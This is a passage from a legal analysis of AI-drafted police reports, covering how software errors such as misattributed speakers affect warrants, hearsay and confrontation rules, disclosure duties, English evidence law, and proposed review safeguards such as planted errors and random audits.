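Without the false sentence, the report still describes illegal pills between the front seats of the driver's car, and that might be enough for probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Supreme Court held that there was probable cause to arrest the front-seat passenger. But the report also omits the passenger's admission, "that's mine". Most federal appeals courts let a judge add facts that an officer left out deliberately or recklessly, and with the admission added, the case for searching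 the driver's phone looks weak.

The driver could show that the error mattered and still lose, because he also has to prove how it got there. The detective who swore the affidavit did not lie. He relied on a colleague's report, which was reasonable, and more so because the report was signed. The Court said in *Franks* that police cannot rescue one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through another who doesn't know it is false. But the patrol officer didn't lie either. He skimmed a fluent draft and missed a wrong name, which a court would probably call negligence.

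The signature identifies who is responsible for the sentence, but it does not give the driver a way to get the warrant thrown out. He can still show the recording to the prosecutor or a jury if he has not already pleaded guilty. Suing the officer is unlikely to help, because federal civil rights claims of this kind also require more than negligence.

### Whether signing an unread draft is reckless

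A defence lawyer can fairly reply that an officer who declares he reviewed a report in detail, when he barely looked at it, has done something worse than make a mistake. If a court called that reckless, the driver would meet the condition he failed to meet above.

Many lower courts borrow their test of recklessness from libel law and ask whether the officer seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to doubt it. In the libel cases, failing to investigate as a prudent person would is not enough by itself to show recklessness, but deliberately avoiding the truth can be. The table applies this test to the sentence about the pouch. Its answers are predictions, since there is no established body of rulings on AI drafts.

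| What the officer did | Likely finding | Could the warrant fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the passenger claim the pouch on the recording, and left the sentence in | Deliberate falsehood | Yes |
| Wondered who had spoken, and chose not to replay it | Recklessness | Yes, if the driver can prove the doubt |
| Read the sentence and believed it | Innocent mistake or negligence | No |
| Skimmed the draft because earlier ones had been good | Probably negligence | Probably not |
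| Signed without reading any of it | Arguably recklessness | Possibly |

The reply works best in the last row. An officer who has not read a sentence cannot believe it, and swearing to it anyway shows indifference to whether it is true. The reply is weaker for an officer who skimmed, which is likely to be far more common. If his last fifty drafts were accurate, he has a reason to trust the next one, even though those drafts are also why he stopped checking.

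The sign-off itself may help the lawyer less than she hopes. If the officer certified a detailed review that never happened, he knowingly made a false statement, but only about his review. Removing that statement from the affidavit leaves the driver's admission in place. She can use the false certification as evidence of his attitude to the whole report, which supports a claim of recklessness but does not prove it.

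Proof is also difficult, because Axon's log can expose only the most hurried reviews. The burden of proof matters in less obvious cases, and at least one state assigns it differently. In Alaska, once a defendant shows that an affidavit contains a false statement, the state must prove that the officer did not make it deliberately or recklessly.

Training could also affect whether a judge finds an officer reckless. An officer who was taught that the software confuses speakers when people talk at once has an obvious reason to doubt a sentence drafted from such a moment, and a judge could more easily find him reckless if he ignores the warning. An officer who received no training can say that he didn't know, which gives some protection to departments that don't train their officers.

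A lawyer might do better to challenge the department. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a sheriff's database still listed a warrant withdrawn five months earlier, and they found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the database error was isolated negligence, but indicated that reckless record-keeping could justify excluding it. The driver's lawyer could argue that a department was reckless if it knew about repeated speaker errors and kept accepting quick signatures. She would need a record of errors across many reports, which nobody has published.

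### A footnote in Chicago

The best-known judicial remark about AI in police reports comes from *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a civil case over federal immigration enforcement. In a 233-page opinion dated 20 November, Ellis (2025) explained why she had restricted the force that agents could use against protesters, clergy and journalists in the Chicago area. Footnote 9 describes body camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a report narrative from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images.

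The footnote is more cautious than many retellings of it. Ellis wrote that "to the extent that" agents used ChatGPT for use-of-force reports, this further undermined their credibility and might explain the reports' inaccuracy. She identified one instance of such use and did not trace any particular false statement to the software.

The inaccuracies were serious. One agent reported that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the video showed them simply standing there when agents first used force. Agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them, but the footage showed agents taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it aside. Parra, a government witness, had based much of his sworn declaration on use-of-force reports, so errors in the reports reached the court through someone who had seldom been in the field. Officers can write inaccurate reports like these without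 AI, so the opinion illustrates Fan's objection at least as well as Ferguson's fears.

The agent's method was much riskier than Draft One. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, called it "the worst of all worlds" in the Associated Press story *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025). Courts judge force by what a reasonable officer would have done in that situation, so they need to know what this officer saw and knew. A model given one sentence and a few pictures must invent most of that. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University added that if the agent used the public version of ChatGPT, he lost control of the images when he uploaded them.

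Lawyers should also be careful about citing the opinion. The plaintiffs dropped their case after most of the agents had left Chicago. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit then vacated the injunction, which they considered overbroad, in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026). They described its factual basis as "up for debate", citing as an example Ellis's blanket finding that the government's witnesses were not credible, and warned future courts not to adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. The decision weakens the footnote as legal authority, though the video of the agent still exists.

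### The Derbyshire allegation

In June 2026, Derbyshire police in England announced that they were investigating a detective for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the officer was off frontline duties and that police had made no arrests.

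Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* cites sources who say a detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and prompted it with particular outcomes in mind. Several rape convictions are now under review. The allegations have not been proved. If they are true, the harm occurred at the stage when prosecutors read case summaries and decide whether to charge, and the people harmed could include victims whose original accounts were truthful.

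Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that by late August, forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Requiring officers to review and sign AI drafts would not prevent the conduct alleged in Derbyshire, because the officer would be approving what he had asked for.

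An earlier British case more closely resembles an officer skimming a draft. Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) reports that West Midlands Police cited an AI-invented match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United in its advice on whether to admit the Israeli club's fans to a game in Birmingham. Officers relied on the invented match, the fans were barred, and the chief constable had to apologise.

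### Does the officer take the blame for the machine?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though here the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over.

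Some of this fits police officers. Axon writes the hidden prompt and chooses the model, and the department chooses the safeguards, but the officer signs the report. It fits best when an officer has no time during a shift to replay the video, or when his user account doesn't let him play it.

But most officers have far more control than those pilots did. They were at the scene, they can usually replay the recording, and they can safely discard the draft and write the report themselves. The term fits the Chicago agent badly, since he chose to use ChatGPT and to give it so little information, and it does not fit the Derbyshire allegation at all.

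It also draws attention away from the driver. An officer who honestly missed an error has a defence to perjury and may receive only a reprimand, while the driver could get a criminal record. In Elish's car comparison, the driver is more like a pedestrian than like anyone inside the car.

Green, writing for prosecutors, worries about the opposite problem, that AI will dilute police accountability by giving officers something else to blame. The law before trial allows both problems. An officer who tells his chief that the software wrote the false sentence has no excuse, because he signed the report. But if he tells a judge the same thing at a *Franks* hearing, it is evidence that he didn't lie, which helps the prosecution defend the warrant.

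## AI-drafted reports under the rules of evidence at trial

If the driver in the invented traffic stop goes to trial, the police report loses much of its influence, because the jury will probably never read it. The report is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine a document. The report is hearsay even when the officer who signed it is in court.

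The sentence about the pouch contains the officer's statement that the driver spoke and the driver's alleged statement that the pouch was his. A defendant's own words are not hearsay when the prosecution offers them against him, so the officer can tell the jury about the admission if he remembers it. The prosecutor has a problem only if the officer doesn't remember the admission and she needs the report to prove it.

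### Why the jury seldom reads the report

Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) lets courts admit many public records without testimony from the officials who made them, but in criminal cases it excludes "a matter observed by law-enforcement personnel". The Senate committee that reviewed the rule in 1974 thought police observations at a crime scene were less reliable than those of other officials because of the "adversarial nature" of the encounter. Many states have a similar rule. In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not avoid the exclusion by using the separate exception for business records. Other courts still admit routine entries, such as serial numbers.

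The exclusion protects defendants, who can sometimes offer a police report as evidence against the prosecution. But the federal rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing or when a judge decides whether to revoke probation. If the driver were already on probation, a judge could rely on the report to send him to prison, although many courts would first weigh his interest in questioning the officer.

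### Using the report to revive a memory

The report affects a trial mostly through the officer's testimony. A witness who has forgotten something may read a document to refresh his memory, put it down and testify about what he now remembers. He need not have written or approved the document. In *Baker v. State* (1977), a Maryland appeals court ruled that a trial judge was wrong to stop a defence lawyer from refreshing one officer's memory with another officer's report. An unedited AI draft could also be used to refresh an officer's memory.

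An officer who testifies is supposed to do so from his memory of the event, not of the report. But experiments on misinformation suggest that he may be unable to tell the two memories apart, and a judge can only take his word for which one he is using. Stanley (2024) argues in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that a court should have two separate pieces of evidence, the recording and the officer's memory. If the report is only an AI summary of the recording, the court has one piece of evidence, the recording, and a summary of it that can reshape the officer's memory.

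Federal Rule 612 lets the defence inspect a document that a witness uses to refresh his memory, question him about it and show the relevant parts to the jury. If he read it before testifying, as officers typically do, the defence has these rights only if the judge decides that justice requires it. The rule covers only the document he used, so if an officer prepared with the signed report, the rule does not entitle the defence to the first draft.

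### Whether signing a draft adopts it

If reading the report does not refresh the officer's memory, the prosecutor can try Rule 803(5), the exception for recorded recollection. It lets a party read a record to the jury when the witness once knew the matter but can no longer recall it well enough to testify fully. The record must accurately reflect what the witness knew, and the witness must have "made or adopted" it while the matter was fresh in his memory. In *United States v. Sawyer* (1979), a federal appeals court allowed this for a tax agent's report despite Rule 803(8), because the agent was in court to answer questions.

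A person adopts a statement, making it their own, by signing or approving it, no matter who or what wrote it. The software wrote the sentence about the pouch, so the prosecutor has to show that the officer adopted it.

There is a strong case that an officer's signature is enough to adopt an AI-drafted report. Witnesses have long adopted text that other people wrote, such as a statement that a detective types and the witness signs. An officer who uses Draft One often signs within hours of the incident, and Axon's default statement covers both his review and his recollection. A court that required him to have chosen every word would also have to exclude many statements that detectives and secretaries typed.

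The opposing argument is that an officer who signs a report without reading it has not adopted it. Congress added the words "or adopted" to the rule in the 1970s, and the Senate committee gave the example of a witness who had not prepared a report but had "merely examined it and found it accurate". On that reading, a witness adopts a record by checking it against his fresh memory. An officer who signs without reading has not done this, and his signature shows only that he wanted to submit the report.

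If the officer signed the report the same day, a judge will probably find that he adopted it, unless he admits he didn't read it. The judge has to decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, a standard the federal advisory committee on evidence rules now wants to write into the rules (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

The defence has a better argument under the separate requirement that the record accurately reflect what the witness knew. Courts disagree about how to prove this accuracy. In *United States v. Porter* (1993), a federal appeals court let the jury hear a signed statement even though the witness would not vouch for it at trial, because the circumstances in which she made it suggested it was accurate. But in *Johnson v. State* (1998), the highest criminal court in Texas required the witness to confirm the record's accuracy at trial,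 and held that a declaration in the signed statement itself was not enough. Under that rule, Axon's sign-off statement could not replace the officer's testimony.

Some of the most useful details in an AI draft may fail the test even if the officer reviewed it carefully. If Matt Gilmore, the Oklahoma City sergeant, never took in his colleague's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, the colour is not something he "once knew", even if he signed the report. The remark is also a second layer of hearsay, so a prosecutor who wants to prove the colour should call the officer who saw the car.

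### An officer who remembers the report but not the stop

Suppose the driver's trial takes place fourteen months after the stop. When the prosecutor asks who claimed the pouch, the officer doesn't remember. He reads his report silently, looks up and answers that the driver did.

With the judge's permission, the defence lawyer asks the officer whether he now remembers the driver saying it. The officer admits that he remembers only what he has just read. The judge tells the jury to disregard the officer's earlier answer, because he was repeating a document instead of testifying from memory.

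The prosecutor then asks to read the sentence aloud as recorded recollection. The defence lawyer asks who chose the words "The driver stated that it was his", and the officer replies that the AI did and he approved them. He says he doesn't remember whether he played the recording, but he always reads his drafts before he signs.

| Rule 803(5) requires that | Prosecution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| He once knew the fact | He was standing beside the car | Two men spoke at once, so he may never have known who claimed the pouch |
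| He cannot recall it now | He has just admitted this | No dispute |
| He made or adopted the record while his memory was fresh | He signed it forty minutes after the stop | He approved wording that read well, without comparing it with his memory |
| The record accurately reflects what he knew | He always reads his drafts | He doesn't remember checking this sentence |

The officer's answer that the AI chose the phrase does little to disprove adoption, because people can adopt words that somebody else chose. It does more to undermine the claim that the sentence is accurate. An officer who typed the sentence himself could reason that he would not have written it unless he had heard the driver say it, but one who approved a draft can say only that he noticed nothing wrong. A judge could rule either way, but should exclude the sentence unless the officer can explain how he checked it.

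If the defence lawyer plays the recording only to show who claimed the pouch, it is not hearsay. If she also wants the jury to believe that the pouch belonged to the passenger, she needs an exception to the hearsay rule. The most likely one covers statements against the speaker's interest. It applies only if the passenger is unavailable as a witness, which he would be if he refused to testify to avoid incriminating himself, and if other circumstances support what he said.

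### When the officer contradicts his report

An officer who watches the footage before trial might instead testify, correctly, that the passenger claimed the pouch, which would contradict his signed report. A lawyer may question him about the conflict, following the procedure in Rule 613. Traditionally, the jury could use such an earlier statement only to judge whether to believe the witness. Under the long-standing version of Rule 801(d)(1)(A), the statement counts as proof of the facts only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing or other proceeding, or in a deposition, so a report typed in a patrol car does not qualify.

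That limit is disappearing in some courts. In its May 2025 minutes, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed an amendment that would let federal juries treat more inconsistent statements as proof, and counted 22 state jurisdictions whose rules were already broader than the federal one. On the usual timetable, the federal change would take effect on 1 December 2026. Under such a rule, a jury could treat the AI's sentence as evidence against the driver even after the officer testified that it was wrong. The officer could say the sentence was never his, but his signature would probably defeat that argument.

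The prosecutor can sometimes also use the report to support an officer's testimony. If the defence accuses the officer of recently inventing the driver's admission, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) may let the prosecutor introduce the report, because the officer signed it long before the alleged invention. The defence lawyer can safely argue instead that the officer learned about the admission from the draft, because then the match between his testimony and his report proves little.

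In California, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer cannot present it as the officer's earlier account. The lawyer can probably still use it to show which sentences the officer left unchanged, because that use does not depend on whether the draft is true.

Lawyers also question officers about omissions. If an officer testifies about a threat that his report does not mention, the jury may suspect that he made it up. If AI drafted the report, he can reply that the software left the threat out. This reply is plausible, but it is awkward because he signed a statement that he had made all necessary edits.

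### Whom the accused can confront

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine the witness. A statement is testimonial if its primary purpose was to establish past events for a prosecution, and arrest reports generally fit that description.

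If the signing officer testifies, the report has an absent speaker only if the model's text is itself a statement. Rule 801 defines a statement as a "person's" assertion or conduct. In *United States v. Washington* (2007) and *United States v. Moon* (2008), federal appeals courts used similar reasoning to hold that the raw output of laboratory instruments was not a statement. Furman gives a practical reason to expect the same result for AI output, which is that hearsay law relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

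Coleman (2026) points out in *Human Confrontation* that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the right of confrontation covers machine assertions, and that the definitions in the evidence rules do not bind the Court when it interprets the Constitution. A police narrative is also quite different from an instrument reading, because an instrument produces a measurement, while Draft One's software determines who spoke, what they meant and what to leave out.

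A human interpreter may be a better comparison. Some federal courts treat the interpreter as a conduit and attribute the statement only to the original speaker. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), another appeals court held that the English version was the interpreter's own statement and that the defendant had a right to question the interpreter. It still upheld her conviction because the law had been unclear. If a person had drafted the traffic stop report from the recording, a court following *Charles* might want that person to testify.

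Coleman would treat machine assertions as testimonial when they replace human statements that would have been testimonial. The prosecution would have to call a "proximate witness", a person closely connected to the system, or lose the evidence. Judges would decide who qualifies by considering the person's involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. Coleman rejects disclosure of the software's code as a substitute because he thinks human dignity requires a human accuser to face the defendant.

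The signing officer has a strong claim to involvement and responsibility, since he attended the stop and signed the report. His claim to knowledge is weaker, because he knows something about the stop but can't explain why the software attributed both men's words to the driver. Coleman suggests that a court might exclude a fully automated laboratory report unless a human had reviewed and checked it. If courts applied this to police reports and accepted any signature as proof of review, they would admit drafts that officers had merely skimmed.

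Current law does not require the witness to remember much. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison counsellor with severe head injuries remembered identifying his attacker from his hospital bed, but did not remember seeing him during the attack. The Supreme Court held that the defence's opportunity to question the counsellor was enough. The opportunity to question an officer who remembers his report but not the stop would probably also be enough, even though the defence could learn almost nothing from him about who claimed the pouch.

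### What *Smith v. Arizona* adds

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) limits the prosecution's ability to call a substitute witness. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at an Arizona crime laboratory, tested suspected drugs and then left her job. At trial, the state called Greggory Longoni, who described what Rast's records showed and gave his "independent opinion" that the items were drugs. The state argued that he mentioned her findings only to explain his opinion.

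The Court disagreed, holding that if an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. *The Problem of Teams* (2026) agrees with commentators who welcomed the decision as a "pro-defendant victory" that clarified the law.

Suppose the officer in the traffic stop has left the police and the prosecutor calls a drugs detective instead. The detective gives his expert opinion that the driver was a dealer, based partly on the report's statement that the driver "admitted the pouch was his". That statement supports his opinion only if it is true, so after *Smith* the prosecutor cannot present it as mere background. If the report is testimonial, the driver has a right to question the officer who signed it.

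It is less clear whether the detective could rely on the report without mentioning it. According to Furman, courts are split, though most appear to read *Smith* as prohibiting that too. The advisory committee postponed any change to Rule 703, which covers the material experts may rely on, because it expects the Supreme Court to settle the question.

But *Smith* does not decide whether an AI model can be the absent witness, since Rast was a person. The Court also left open whether her notes and report were testimonial. A first draft raises a similar question, because a court could treat it as a working document and the signed report as the accusation. The decision does help the defence on one point, because the Court held that a state's evidence rules do not control whether a statement comes in for its truth. A prosecutor therefore cannot settle the constitutional question about AI text just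 by pointing to the word "person" in Rule 801.

### What the prosecution must hand over

*Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the defence only if there is a reasonable probability that it would change the result. Stanley asks whether this duty extends to the first draft, which depends on what the draft contains. If the draft had the passenger claiming the pouch and the officer changed this to the driver, the defence should get the draft. If the draft and the report are identical, the draft helps the defence show who wrote the sentence but adds little to the recording.

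Prosecutors are responsible for disclosing police-held evidence that favours the defence, even if the police never showed it to them. It is less clear whether this responsibility covers records that only the vendor holds. Ferguson also considers it unsettled whether police must keep the audit logs and give them to the defence.

After a prosecution witness testifies in a federal trial, a separate law called the Jencks Act lets the defence demand his earlier statements on the same subject, whether or not they are favourable to the defence. A written statement counts if the witness made it and "signed or otherwise adopted or approved" it. Congress had this definition in mind when it added adoption to the rule on recorded recollection. State prosecutors follow their own states' disclosure rules.

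The signed report clearly counts, but the first draft probably does not, because the officer had not yet approved it. The defence could argue that pressing Insert was approval, but in Draft One that button only opens the text for editing.

The act also covers recordings of a witness's own spoken statements. If the officer dictates extra details for the software to include, a recording of that dictation would probably qualify. It would also be better evidence of what the officer remembered than anything the model wrote, but Axon does not store it.

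If a department did not save the first draft, the defence faces the bad faith rule from *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Police in Tucson had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been abducted and sexually assaulted. Larry Youngblood argued that tests on properly stored clothing might have cleared him. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the clothing was only "potentially useful evidence" and he had not shown that the police acted in bad faith. Youngblood went to prison, and newer DNA tests cleared him in 2000.

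An unsaved draft is only potentially useful evidence, because nobody can now show what it contained. The defence could cite the Axon manager's remark about "disclosure headaches" to show bad faith. But the manager worked for the vendor, and bad faith depends on whether the police knew the evidence could help the defendant when they lost it. An officer who closed a browser tab after signing probably didn't consider whether the draft could help the defendant.

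The argument is stronger for recent cases, because American departments can now save first drafts. A department that leaves that feature off after defence lawyers have repeatedly asked for drafts would have a weaker excuse. In California it would also be breaking the law, though that alone would not prove bad faith. Some state courts, including those of Connecticut and Tennessee, have rejected the bad faith requirement under their own constitutions and weigh how important the lost evidence was. Even in those states, the driver's complaint about the draft may fail if he has the recording, which is better evidence of who claimed the pouch.

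### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require a party who offers AI output without an expert witness to prove that the output is reliable. The advisory committee published a version in August 2025, and many commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the term to "artificial intelligence" and added a requirement to notify the other side, but it did not recommend adopting the rule. The standing committee that oversees it took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

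The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents companies and their defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in autumn 2026 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule is probably years away, since in May it was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

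The current draft would probably not cover a police report that an officer has signed. It applies only to AI output that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", and Rule 702 governs expert testimony. An officer who says that the driver claimed the pouch is giving ordinary testimony about what he heard. The prosecutor could also argue that the officer's signature made the report his own statement rather than AI output.

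The defence has a better argument if the prosecutor offers the software's transcript to prove who spoke, because separating overlapping voices by computer is more like an expert's analysis. The committee's draft note extends the rule to a technician who prints out an answer without knowing whether the method is valid. An officer who relied on the speaker labels without listening to the audio is in a similar position.

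The draft note also lists questions for judges that would be useful for police reports, such as whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the other side can reproduce or audit the output. Furman reports that meeting the reliability standard would ordinarily require an expert. Under the present draft, prosecutors would avoid both these questions and the need for an expert by using a signed narrative.

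### Signed statements in England and Wales

English courts give a signature more direct effect. Under section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a written statement can serve as evidence as if the witness had given it in court, as long as the other side receives a copy and does not object in time. The witness must sign the statement, declare that it is true to the best of her knowledge and belief, and acknowledge that she could be prosecuted for wilfully stating anything she knows to be false or does not believe to be true.

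A court can therefore hear the statement without calling the witness, whether she is a victim or a police officer. This saves time when nobody disputes her account. But the defence has to decide whether to object, and a lawyer who sees a fluent statement with a proper declaration has little reason to suspect that software supplied one of its details.

If the defence objects, the witness normally has to testify. Section 139 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets her refresh her memory from a document she "made or verified" earlier, if she testifies that it records what she remembered at the time. "Verified" seems to require more than "adopted", though a court might accept a signature as verification. If she contradicts the statement, section 119 of the Act lets the court treat the earlier statement as evidence of the facts it states.

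Early drafts are more likely to reach the defence in England and Wales than in the United States. According to Calder and colleagues, a draft that contains invented details should go on the schedule of unused material, the list of relevant items that the prosecution holds but does not rely on. They add that there is no consensus yet on how to treat everything the software produces along the way. Hertfordshire's police had to disclose every version of both the transcript and the statement.

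Lawyers can also use these drafts unfairly against a truthful witness. A defence lawyer who found ADA's invented description of a woman in an early draft could suggest that the witness had changed her story, even though she had never described the woman. Calder and colleagues warn that many rounds of drafting could make it look as if the police had influenced her account. If software makes two officers' statements nearly identical, a lawyer could accuse the officers of collusion.

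Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets English judges exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. This power does not depend on who made or adopted a statement, so a judge could use it to exclude an AI-drafted one without first deciding whether the software's words had become the witness's own.

Police officers could draft a witness's statement long before they had AI. *Officer's actions examined after contact with a vulnerable victim of domestic abuse* (2026), from the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, describes a Kent officer who urgently needed a woman's statement in February 2021. He drafted four pages before she arrived at the station and emailed them to her so she could note any changes or additions. A witness in that position can honestly sign the section 9 declaration if she believes every sentence,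 even if she believes some of them only because the officer wrote them.

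## Ways of making review more than a signature

An officer who opens an AI draft before writing anything is in much the same position as the woman in Kent, who read an officer's version of events before she had given her own. Several proposals would change what officers do before signing, and others would check reports afterwards or keep the software out of some cases.

### Recording the officer's account first

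Stanley, writing for the ACLU, thinks officers should give their account of an incident before they see any video or other evidence, especially after a serious incident such as a police shooting. In the invented traffic stop, the officer would spend a few minutes in his car dictating what he saw, heard and did. The software would save that recording before it let him open the footage or a draft. If he had said that the passenger claimed the pouch, he would see when he read the draft that its sentence about the driver conflicted with his recording. If he had said he wasn't sure which man spoke, he would know which passage to replay.

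An early account also makes it harder for a dishonest officer to fit his story to the footage. Stanley points out that an officer who has watched the video can lie about something illegal once he knows the camera missed it. An AI draft could also include a background remark that the officer never heard but that would justify a search he had already made. If the officer had already filed his own account, a lawyer could see that the justification came later.

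Stanley would limit the software to transcribing the officer's spoken account and tidying it into an editable draft, and would have the department keep the audio. With only one person talking, the software would be unlikely to confuse speakers. The draft would omit details the officer had forgotten, such as the colour of a car, but he could add them after watching the footage if he stated in the report that he had done so.

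The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Experiments on misinformation show that a false report can change what people remember, so an account the officer gives before reading the draft should be better evidence of his memory. Nobody seems to have tested whether recording that account makes signed reports more accurate. Recording it takes a few minutes per report, and the department has to store the recording because Axon doesn't keep dictation. Defence lawyers could also present any difference between the two accounts as a lie, even though honest people forget things.

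### Adams's "middle-to-middle" workflow

Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, told RTI that it isn't realistic to tell officers not to use tools this good, but he would change when they use them. In what he calls an end-to-end workflow, the software turns the recording into a finished narrative. In a "middle-to-middle" workflow, the officer starts with an outline, rough notes or dictation. The model turns this into readable prose, and the officer then reads and edits every sentence.

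Adams wants officers to keep doing the work that fixes an incident in their memory. "Writing is the act of thinking," he said. This is plausible, but he didn't cite a trial with police reports. Unless the department saves the notes, his proposal also protects the evidence less than the ACLU's, because nobody can later separate what the officer remembered from what the model added.

The Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports* describes a police officer in Las Cruces, New Mexico, whose 2025 report turned out to be open to challenge. According to the city's outside auditor, OIR Group, the officer admitted that he "could not recall which sections were generated by AI". Saved notes would have shown which facts he had supplied.

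The main drawback of adding notes at the start and sentence-by-sentence editing at the end is the time they take. Officers in Manchester saved no measurable time even though they started from a complete draft, so a department should not expect this workflow to save any. The workflow would also be hard to enforce. Software could make an officer confirm each sentence separately, but he could click through 25 confirmations without reading any of the sentences.

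### Linking each sentence to the footage

An officer is more likely to check a sentence if checking it takes seconds. Suppose that clicking on "The driver stated that it was his" played the part of the recording the sentence came from. The officer would hear two voices and could correct who said it. A sentence with no matching part would appear without a link, so he would know that he had to support it from memory. That would help him catch invented statements without playing the whole recording.

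Mustafa and Husain, who tested AI pipelines on British body camera footage, propose three conditions for using such systems in police records:

- **Traceability:** a reader can trace each claim to the part of the footage that should support it.
- **Failure visibility:** users can see where the system fails, for example because its developers publish separate error rates for noisy and long recordings.
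- **Contestability:** people can challenge a claim, for which they need to know that AI generated it, which footage it cites, which version of the model produced it and how often the system errs in similar conditions.

They also sort tasks into two readiness levels. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks the output before relying on it, as when an analyst compares a seized knife with the software's suggested match from a catalogue. At the "Verify" level, someone must check every output against the source. They put all the body camera tasks at "Verify", so an officer who reads a draft without playing the recording hasn't met their standard.

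If a 400-word report has 25 sentences and each sentence links to a clip that takes 20 seconds to play, playing them all would take just over eight minutes. Mustafa and Husain did not measure checking time, and they warn that verification may only shift the burden of review. The links would also be imprecise. When their best pipeline found a real event, the time it gave overlapped with the correct time by 0.44 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two ten-second clips would score about the same if one started four seconds after the other, so the software should also play some of the recording before and after each linked clip.

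A link can also make a wrong sentence look as if somebody has checked it, as Mustafa and Husain acknowledge. In an earlier experiment, doctors were much more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with a citation. The transcript may contain the same mistake as the draft, so the link should play the audio and not just highlight the transcript. The nearest existing feature is Axon's side-by-side view of draft, transcript and video, but the officer has to find the right moment in it. Links would not reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from. But if the links stayed in the signed report, they would save a defence lawyer who has five hours per case a good deal of searching.

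### Planting realistic errors and counting the misses

Draft One can already insert absurd sentences into a draft, but these only test whether the officer skimmed the report. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting errors that AI is likely to make and recording whether officers correct them. If only a few officers keep missing the errors, they may need more training, but if most do, the department has a wider problem.

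Carnegie Mellon University research described in the Federation's memo suggests that such a test would find many missed errors. Experienced officers corrected prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo doesn't give a catch rate, and the officers were taking part in a university exercise without any training in editing AI text. Still, the exercise is closer to police work than the medical studies are.

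Airports have used a similar test for years, in which software adds fake guns and explosives to X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the results sent to the national database were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration had not analysed them nationally. When the agency did analyse several months of results, it concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant but were of little use for designing training, because the software chose them at random. A police department that wants to learn from planted errors should therefore choose them by type, such as statements attributed to the wrong speaker or denials left out, and report how often officers catch each type.

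Individual scores would be unreliable at first. An officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A department that pooled the results from 400 planted errors could estimate its overall rate to within about five percentage points.

Planting realistic errors is also more dangerous than planting absurd ones like the squirrels. The software would have to remove any that the officer missed, or a false admission could end up in a real case. Even then, the officer would have read a plausible falsehood about an incident he may have to testify about, which can distort his memory of it (the misinformation effect). Planting the errors in drafts about closed or staged incidents would be safer, but officers would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than they do at the end of a shift.

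### Auditing a random sample of signed reports

Audits measure the errors that remain after all other checks. The department picks signed reports at random, and an auditor compares each one with the whole recording. Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the US Department of Justice that his department would do this every month, with a first-line supervisor checking that each report matched the footage. The Federation cites Boulder's audits as an example. Redfearn said he had seen no problems with the software, but neither he nor the Federation gives an error rate.

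A supervisor who audits reports that he or a colleague approved has a reason to find nothing wrong. An outside auditor would be better and should not know which reports involved AI. The department also needs to decide what counts as a material error before the audit begins.

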